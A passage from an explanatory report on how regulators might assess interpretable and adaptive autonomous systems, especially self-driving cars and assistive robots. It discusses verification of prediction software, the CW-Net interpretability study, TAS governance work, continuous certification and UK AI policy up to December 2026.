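At a German T-junction, Brewitt and colleagues proved that the software always rates a left turn as the most probable goal for a car in the left-turn lane. The equivalent claim for the straight-on lane failed. The solver found a car in that lane, angled slightly left and 78 metres from its goal, to which the software gave an 80% chance of turning left. Brewitt and colleagues judged this reasonable and proved the weaker claim that a car in this lane always has more than a 20% chance of going straight on. The counterexample is odd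 because the car's speed is zero and it is still decelerating. The solver can return any combination of numbers that the engineers haven't excluded, even if real cars rarely produce it.

They also checked 47 trees from four road layouts for two broader properties. In 43 of them, being in the correct lane for a goal never lowered the estimated probability of that goal. In 44, stopping for oncoming traffic never lowered the estimated probability that a car was turning across it.

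These proofs show what the software outputs for given inputs. They don't show that the prediction is correct or that the sensors measured the inputs accurately. When a check fails, somebody has to decide whether the software or the stated property is wrong. Brewitt and colleagues kept the software and revised their expectations. That may have been the right decision, but a regulator would want to see their reasons for it.

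A neural network was the most accurate method overall. GRIT's trees were about as accurate at two junctions and slightly less accurate at a third and at a roundabout. Hawasly and colleagues fairly describe GRIT's accuracy as similar to that of deep learning, but a regulator that insisted on interpretable predictions might sometimes get less accurate ones.

### Reasons for people outside the company

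The TAS programme's roadmap, which Ramamoorthy co-signed, draws on a study of automated loan decisions to describe what explanations can do for people who didn't build the system. A bank can tell an applicant why it refused a loan, which helps the applicant correct a mistake or contest the decision. The bank can also use explanations to check that its decisions comply with the rules and to show others that they do.

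According to the roadmap, existing guidance doesn't define what counts as an explanation or how to construct one. The roadmap therefore calls for designers to decide the purpose and audience of explanations when they specify a system. This includes explanations needed after a crash, which investigators may be unable to reconstruct if designers haven't planned for them.

In the roadmap's medical example, systems that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays were relying on irrelevant features of the images, so their high scores didn't show that they could recognise the disease. A regulator who looked only at accuracy could miss this. An explanation showing which parts of the image a system relied on might have exposed the problem. A test on X-rays from a different hospital might have done so too, without anybody looking inside the model. But the test could miss the problem if the irrelevant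 features were the same in both hospitals, and an explanation could help a tester decide which images to try.

In 2023 Ramamoorthy and 13 others answered a UK government consultation on AI. In their response to *AI regulation* (Krook, Downer and colleagues, 2023), they call for stronger transparency rules for automated decisions with a "direct, material impact on people's lives or livelihoods". They argue that an organisation should disclose both that it used AI and the reasons for its decision, including the variables the algorithm considered, so that people can challenge the decision and third parties can look for bias.

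The examples come from welfare. Australia's Robodebt scheme issued $1.2 billion of incorrect debt notices because of a faulty income calculation, and an algorithm in Rotterdam was biased towards investigating people who couldn't speak Dutch. These cases support disclosure and auditing more than they support interpretable AI. An income calculation can be easy to follow and still be wrong, and being easy to follow doesn't help if nobody outside the organisation sees it.

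The argument also applies differently to driving, because a pedestrian can't appeal against a car's decision not to brake the way a person can appeal against a debt notice after reading the reasons for it. The reasons for the car's decision would mainly help investigators, and regulators deciding whether other cars have the same fault.

### Does the explanation give the real cause?

Software can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it made its decision. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem on a real car. Its method, CW-Net, from MIT and the self-driving company Motional, modifies a neural network that scores several possible paths and chooses the best.

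Kenny and colleagues replaced the layer that produced the final score with two new layers. The first rates each path on concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". The second computes the path's score from those ratings alone, so the concepts on the driver's display are the ones that determined the choice. In simulation, the change affected driving performance by less than 1%.

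On a private track, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place.

The car also stopped reliably for a cyclist, but the rating for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and became more cautious, switching to self-driving mode only at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner wasn't set up to use that information. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a backup system had braked instead. A test that recorded only whether the car stopped would have passed the car. This is good evidence that interpretability can reveal dangerous faults, although Motional's engineers still had to investigate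 to find the cause. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes the planner as an early experimental version with "notable gaps", so it probably had more faults to find than a finished product would.

CW-Net's design ensures that the concept ratings cause the decision, but not that each rating measures the concept it is labelled with. The system was trained on 130 million labelled scenes, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, but its precision on new data was only 23%, so most of the concepts it reported did not match the labels. In a separate MIT News article from March 2026, De Santis explains that models using predefined concepts "might secretly use concepts we are unaware of", because training rewards them for performance. A rating labelled "close to cyclist" might therefore also carry information about something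 else. It is safest to treat such an explanation as a hypothesis and test it, as the team did by removing the cone.

### Who benefits from an explanation?

Krook and colleagues warn that explanations can worsen performance when the people using them differ in expertise. They conclude that transparency may depend on education about AI as well as on the systems themselves.

More recent evidence is mixed. In an online study of the track events, Kenny and colleagues found that CW-Net's explanations improved the understanding of eight out of nine Motional drivers and engineers, and of 27 out of 30 members of the public. The two groups improved by similar amounts, but nine experts are too few to rule out a difference. The study also used events where the safety driver's first guess had been wrong, which left plenty of room for improvement.

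In a second study, which used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas, the explanations improved people's awareness of what the car was doing in surprising situations and didn't worsen it in ordinary ones. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages, and that nobody has yet shown that the method reduces crashes.

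In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), people worked on a task with an AI agent, and those who received no explanations performed somewhat better than those who did. The difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.136), but an earlier study had found that explanations can make experts perform worse, perhaps by disrupting the understanding they already have.

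Regulators have a different task from the people in these studies. A safety driver wants to know what one car will do in the next few seconds, while a regulator has to decide whether a whole fleet should be on the road. An explanation of a single decision helps a regulator only if it reveals a fault that affects many journeys, as the one about the cyclist did. The TAS roadmap therefore calls for explanations that go beyond single decisions and show what information a system depends on.

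### Cars that learn the whole task

An end-to-end driving system learns to drive from sensor data without separately designed stages for perception, prediction and planning. Hawasly and colleagues mention this as an alternative to their own approach, which puts learned components inside an architecture designed for safety. If an end-to-end car drives better, it is hard to see why a regulator should insist on the extra structure.

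Structure doesn't always make performance worse. Flash, a later Five AI predictor that Ramamoorthy helped to develop, combines learned parts with equations that keep its predicted paths physically possible. Hawasly and colleagues report that its accuracy matched the best methods of the time, especially over longer periods. But that comparison is from 2022, and end-to-end driving has since become commercial. Wayve, which specialises in it, supplies the software for Uber's supervised cars in London.

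British law doesn't appear to stand in its way. The Automated Vehicles Act's test for authorisation and the topics that ITS UK lists from the draft safety principles are all about what the car does, and none of them requires a person to be able to follow the network's reasoning. The developer still needs convincing evidence about the car's behaviour, and Zenzic's *DriveSafeAI* page says Wayve and the University of Warwick are working on methods for producing it. Tomov suggests that technology like CW-Net "could transition from research to a requirement" as regulators ask for more transparency, an outcome in which Motional would have an interest.

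A long record of safe driving can justify confidence in a network that nobody understands, so interpretability isn't strictly necessary. It matters more when the record is short, or when an update makes it unclear how much of the old record still applies. It also matters after something goes wrong. When Motional's engineers investigated the cyclist fault, they could establish that the car had detected the cyclist but the planner had no access to the detection, because perception and planning were separate. An end-to-end network may have no such boundary to inspect. Kenny and colleagues expect their method to work on these systems too, but the car in their track tests had a separate planner. A regulator could reasonably approve an end-to-end car based on its driving record and still require its developer to show that engineers can find out why it did something unexpected.

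## How should rules and regulators adapt to machines that keep changing?

The TAS Governance Node, which Ramamoorthy led, started from the idea that regulators should begin their work before a machine is finished. It says on its website that autonomous systems will need formal and informal governance that "must be co-designed with the systems themselves".

Timing matters because some rules work only if the machine was designed to support them. Suppose a company updates its hospital delivery robot every month. The regulator allows map corrections without a new approval, but requires new tests whenever the company retrains the part that detects people. That rule works only if the map and the detector are separate and the company can show that changing one doesn't affect the other. If a single network does both jobs, the rule can't be applied, and rebuilding the robot at that stage would be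 expensive. Accident records raise the same problem, because nobody can recover data that the robot never stored.

Early involvement also carries a risk, since officials who helped shape a design may find it hard to reject. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper on lessons from the TAS programme and similar projects, is more favourable, suggesting that developing rules with companies could help governments learn what the companies already know. (Ramamoorthy is not among its listed authors or participants.) A regulator could get some of this benefit at less risk by separating the people who advise on a design from those who decide whether to approve it.

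### What the governance node planned and produced

In his November 2021 talk, Ramamoorthy describes a 42-month project in two phases. In the first 24 months, six postdoctoral researchers would develop frameworks and small demonstrators. In the last 18 months, four would work on large case studies with partners and a regulatory sandbox. Such a sandbox lets companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed.

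The node had four teams. One studied law and society, and another modelled causes, explanations and responsibility. A third built software tools, using mathematical verification and language processing. The fourth studied how people design and use these systems in practice.

The partners included Microsoft, BAE Systems, Thales, NVIDIA and NASA's Ames research centre. The Civil Aviation Authority was the only safety regulator among the partners. The University of Edinburgh said the node would also try out its methods in health and social care, but no medical device regulator was a partner.

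According to Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, a project page from a research institute in Nottingham, the node also hoped to reduce the time it takes to certify a typical autonomous system and to give regulators guidance. Design Informatics' *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Governance and Regulation* lists five papers from the work. Two are about helping vehicle designers reason about the law, including law that is inconsistent or uncertain, which is the difficulty with the Highway Code. The other three deal with legal prompts for designers, the risks of AI, and trust in medical AI, and none of the five is about how long certification takes.

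Ramamoorthy didn't co-write any of the five. Lachlan Urquhart co-wrote all of them, so the list probably covers only one part of the node's work.

There is no public sign that the sandbox took place. It may have run privately or in a reduced form, but if so, other regulators can learn little from it. The gap matters because a sandbox would have tested the node's central idea on a working system with a regulator present.

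### Who is responsible for what?

The TAS roadmap, which grew out of a workshop in September 2021, contains a fuller version of the governance argument. At the workshop, a speaker from each area of the programme identified a research challenge. The roadmap doesn't name the governance speaker or the writer of the governance passage. Ramamoorthy led the governance area and signed the roadmap, so he presumably accepted the argument, but someone else may have worded it.

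For automated vehicles, the roadmap suggests shared libraries of test scenarios, more use of simulation, and audits by independent third parties. These suggestions resemble Five AI's 2019 certification proposal, but the roadmap does not specify whether any scenarios would stay secret.

The roadmap also calls for tools that expose where a system fails. These would measure its errors, search for inputs that make it fail, and show what information its decisions depend on. Suppose such a tool showed that a car detects pedestrians reliably only under street lighting. A regulator could then restrict the car to lit streets at night until the company fixed the problem.

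But the roadmap attributes most failures to the teams and organisations around the machine. It therefore concludes that regulation must begin with "a comprehensive mapping of responsibilities", and that engineers should then fit technical solutions to that map.

In a supervised robotaxi service, one company might write the driving software and another employ the supervisors. If the supervisors start to miss hazards late in their shifts, an engineer might install a camera that detects drowsiness. Someone mapping responsibilities would first ask who sets shift lengths, who receives the camera's alerts and who can take a car off the road. The camera won't achieve much if nobody has the authority to take a car off the road.

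The claim that most failures start with organisations is hard to test, because people can describe almost any failure that way. Motional's planner couldn't use the detection of a cyclist, which was a software fault, but one could equally blame the team that let the car onto the track with that fault. The case for mapping doesn't depend on the claim, because somebody must have the authority to order a repair whatever caused the fault, and finding out who that is takes little effort. The map will also need updating, for instance when a company changes its software supplier.

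### Certification that continues in use

The call for continuous certification comes from a different part of the TAS programme, the functionality node, which studied systems that change in use. The roadmap calls for assurance to continue while the system runs but doesn't describe a procedure.

Regulators could certify limits on behaviour and leave the learned part free to change within them. A drone that is learning to land in gusty wind might have to stay below a set descent speed. A simple monitor would check the speed many times a second and hand control to a fixed, well-tested program if the drone went too fast. The certificate would cover the limit, the monitor and the fallback program, so it would remain valid as the drone learned. But this doesn't solve the problem of unwritten requirements.

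The other option is to watch results, which takes longer than it might seem. Suppose 1,000 self-driving cars each cover 100 miles a day, and have accidents at the 2016 British rate of one reported to the police every 2.4 million miles. In a 30-day month they would drive 3 million miles and have 1.25 such accidents on average. Now suppose an update doubles the rate to 2.5 a month. If accidents happen independently, and the regulator investigates any month with three or more, then:

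- without a bad update, the chance of an investigation is 1 − e^(−1.25)(1 + 1.25 + 1.25²/2), or about 13%
- after the bad update, it is 1 − e^(−2.5)(1 + 2.5 + 2.5²/2), or about 46%

The regulator would therefore fail to detect a doubled accident rate within the first month more than half the time, and by then the company might have released another update. Monitoring more common events, such as emergency braking, would give faster warnings, but someone would first have to show that these events predict accidents.

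A regulator could also forbid learning during operation. RAi UK reports that this is the rule in defence and security, where the aim is to keep people as accountable as possible. The ban is a sensible default where a mistake could be catastrophic and adapting brings little benefit, but it would be a poor rule for the child's mobility device.

The TAS Functionality Node has since closed. A key finding in its farewell message is roughly where the roadmap began: changing functions raise "significant considerations" for how people specify, verify and regulate these systems.

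### What 14 researchers asked for in 2023

In June 2023 Ramamoorthy and 13 others responded to the British government's white paper *AI regulation*. Four of the 14 came from the governance node, and the group didn't attribute answers to individual members. The government had proposed that existing regulators each apply five principles in their own sector: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest decisions.

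The government asked whether the law should require regulators to have "due regard" to these principles. Krook and colleagues said yes, because a duty would strengthen regulators' mandates, but they worried that it could make regulators less able to respond to change. They wanted the duty to have "a degree of flexibility and inbuilt exceptions", and suggested that the law could also require periodic review.

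They were less happy with how people get redress. Somebody harmed by an AI system often has to rely on data protection rights and bring a case alone, perhaps without knowing that an employer or public body used AI. The response favours continuous monitoring and independent assurance across organisations. It also proposes a central, easy way to report concerns about AI, modelled on the Yellow Card scheme, Britain's system for reporting side effects of medicines and problems with medical devices.

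The group didn't think existing law would allocate liability fairly. They suggested independent checks when a system passes from its developer to the organisation that will use it. For high-risk systems where nobody can establish who was at fault, they suggested strict liability (which requires no proof of fault), compulsory insurance or compensation funds. A compensation fund is one of the more practical ideas in the response because it can pay victims before anyone has explained the network's behaviour. It does less to prevent further accidents, unless companies that cause more harm also pay more into the fund.

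The firmest request is that developers of foundation models, large general-purpose models that other companies adapt, be required to provide documents showing that a model is "safe enough" before releasing it. The documents would include information about the model's training data and performance and an assessment of its likely impact. Independent auditors would judge whether the model met set thresholds. This is close to a safety case, but a general-purpose model has no single use or setting to make the case for. The response proposes several kinds of evaluation for these models but doesn't specify the thresholds.

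To do all of this, regulators need staff who can understand the evidence. At a workshop in May 2023, regulators from several industries told the TAS hub that they didn't have enough technical experts on AI. Krook and colleagues concluded that the government's proposed sandbox wouldn't work well unless regulators recruited more.

### Who checks a flexible regulator?

The group wanted both firm duties and flexible rules, which are in tension. A duty to have "due regard" to a principle is already weak, since it generally requires a regulator to consider the principle properly without dictating the result. If the law adds exceptions, a regulator could meet its duty while changing very little. The response doesn't specify who would decide whether an exception was justified.

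Periodic review helps only if somebody outside the regulator carries it out or reads the results. Courts can do some of this, but RAi UK warns that flexible rules often leave important decisions to judges who have little technical input. It might be better for Parliament to fix the required level of safety and the review dates, and let the regulator change the tests, publishing its reasons each time. The Automated Vehicles Act already does something like this by setting a standard and letting ministers revise more detailed principles.

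Another difficulty is that regulations and technical standards take three to five years to change, while technical progress typically comes in sprints of 6 to 12 months, according to RAi UK. A rule that names a particular test could be several product generations old when it takes effect, which is a good argument for keeping tests out of the statute.

Flexibility doesn't make repeated approval cheaper, though. Suppose a company updates its product six times a year and each update needs an approval that costs £50,000. The annual bill is £300,000, which is 30% of revenue for a company that earns £1 million and 0.03% for one that earns £1 billion. RAi UK gives no prices, but it says audits are costly and require expertise that smaller organisations often lack.

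A small company facing this bill would probably combine its updates into one or two a year. That could make its product less safe, because a repair ready in February might not reach users until autumn. A regulator could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance which kinds of change need only a short test report, and by letting urgent safety repairs go out before the full review. Exempting small companies altogether would be harder to defend, since a wheelchair that tips over is just as dangerous when a small company made it.

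### British policy in December 2026

Britain still has no dedicated AI act. In September 2026, Lord Wood of Anfield, answering for the government, said existing regulators would continue to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The 14 researchers commented on essentially the same approach in 2023.

Two weeks earlier, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had criticised the results in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee, drawn from both Houses, calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and says no single body coordinates AI regulation. It wants an AI bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. It also objects that powerful developers can pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, and argues that responsibility should rest with whoever is best placed to prevent the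 harm. That rule would be useful to anyone drawing up the roadmap's map of responsibilities.

The UK government is in no hurry to legislate on AI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, 2026). In December, Business Quarter reported that ministers would seek international agreement on safeguards before introducing dedicated legislation (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

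On 30 November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out what that agreement might contain. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and the public can be confident that AI is a force for good. In a transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham adds that the experts might work inside the AI companies.

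The second and third aims overlap with the 2023 response but differ from it in large ways. Burnham wants developers to report incidents, while Krook and colleagues also wanted a way for ordinary people to report harm. A developer may not know that its model has treated a job applicant unfairly, or may have reasons not to report it. The aims are also proposals for other countries to discuss. For now, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them evaluations by the government's AI Security Institute, whereas Krook and colleagues wanted documented safety to be a condition of release.

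Burnham's speech was mainly about the most advanced models. The latest Budget put another £500 million towards testing them, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This may ease the shortage of experts at the AI Security Institute, but the regulator of a hospital robot may still have too few.

The AI Growth Lab, a proposed sandbox for the whole economy, is the policy closest to the governance node's own plans. techUK's *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment* notes that robotics was one of the government's three main examples. The government also asked how it could make successful rule changes permanent through secondary legislation, which ministers can pass more quickly than an act. In March 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government intended to introduce legislation for the lab, according to Westminster Brief's *AI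 growth lab*. Narayan was still describing what the lab "would" do in a June answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

If it opens, the Growth Lab could provide the evidence missing from the governance node's record, but it would have to publish its failures as well as its successes. RAi UK recommends mandatory publication for public-sector AI trials, citing a report that 11 out of 12 had ended early.

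### Machines fitted to one person

Ramamoorthy set up the Centre for AI in Assistive Autonomy. Assistive machines are hard to regulate because adapting to the user can be their main purpose. According to the TAS roadmap, a user's needs may drift gradually, change suddenly or follow a recurring pattern, as they might for an elderly person or someone recovering from surgery.

After a few months of adapting to its user, each device may behave differently. If 1,000 people each use a device ten times a day, the maker collects data on 10,000 uses a day, which is good evidence about the software they share. But it has data on only ten uses a day of any one person's version, and that version may change again next week. A regulator could set limits that apply to every user, such as a top speed, and let the device adapt within them. It would be harder to limit how much help the device gives, because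 the right amount differs between users.

In September 2025 the university's Generative AI Laboratory (GAIL) announced Ramamoorthy as its first permanent director. The announcement mentions ethical frameworks but makes no proposals for regulation. The Engineer's *Edinburgh University launches generative AI initiative* reports that the laboratory would work on ethical, legal and regulatory frameworks with the university's Centre for Technomoral Futures. In *Subramanian Ramamoorthy*, his profile for the Centre for AI in Assistive Autonomy, he lists governance among the subjects he has worked on but does not say what regulators should do.

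Ramamoorthy appears to have said very little in public about regulation in 2025 and 2026. The main exception is his 2026 lecture to doctoral students, where he presents safety cases as the alternative to heavy-handed rules. A developer can revise a safety case after every update, but a regulator with few technical staff may struggle to read every revision.
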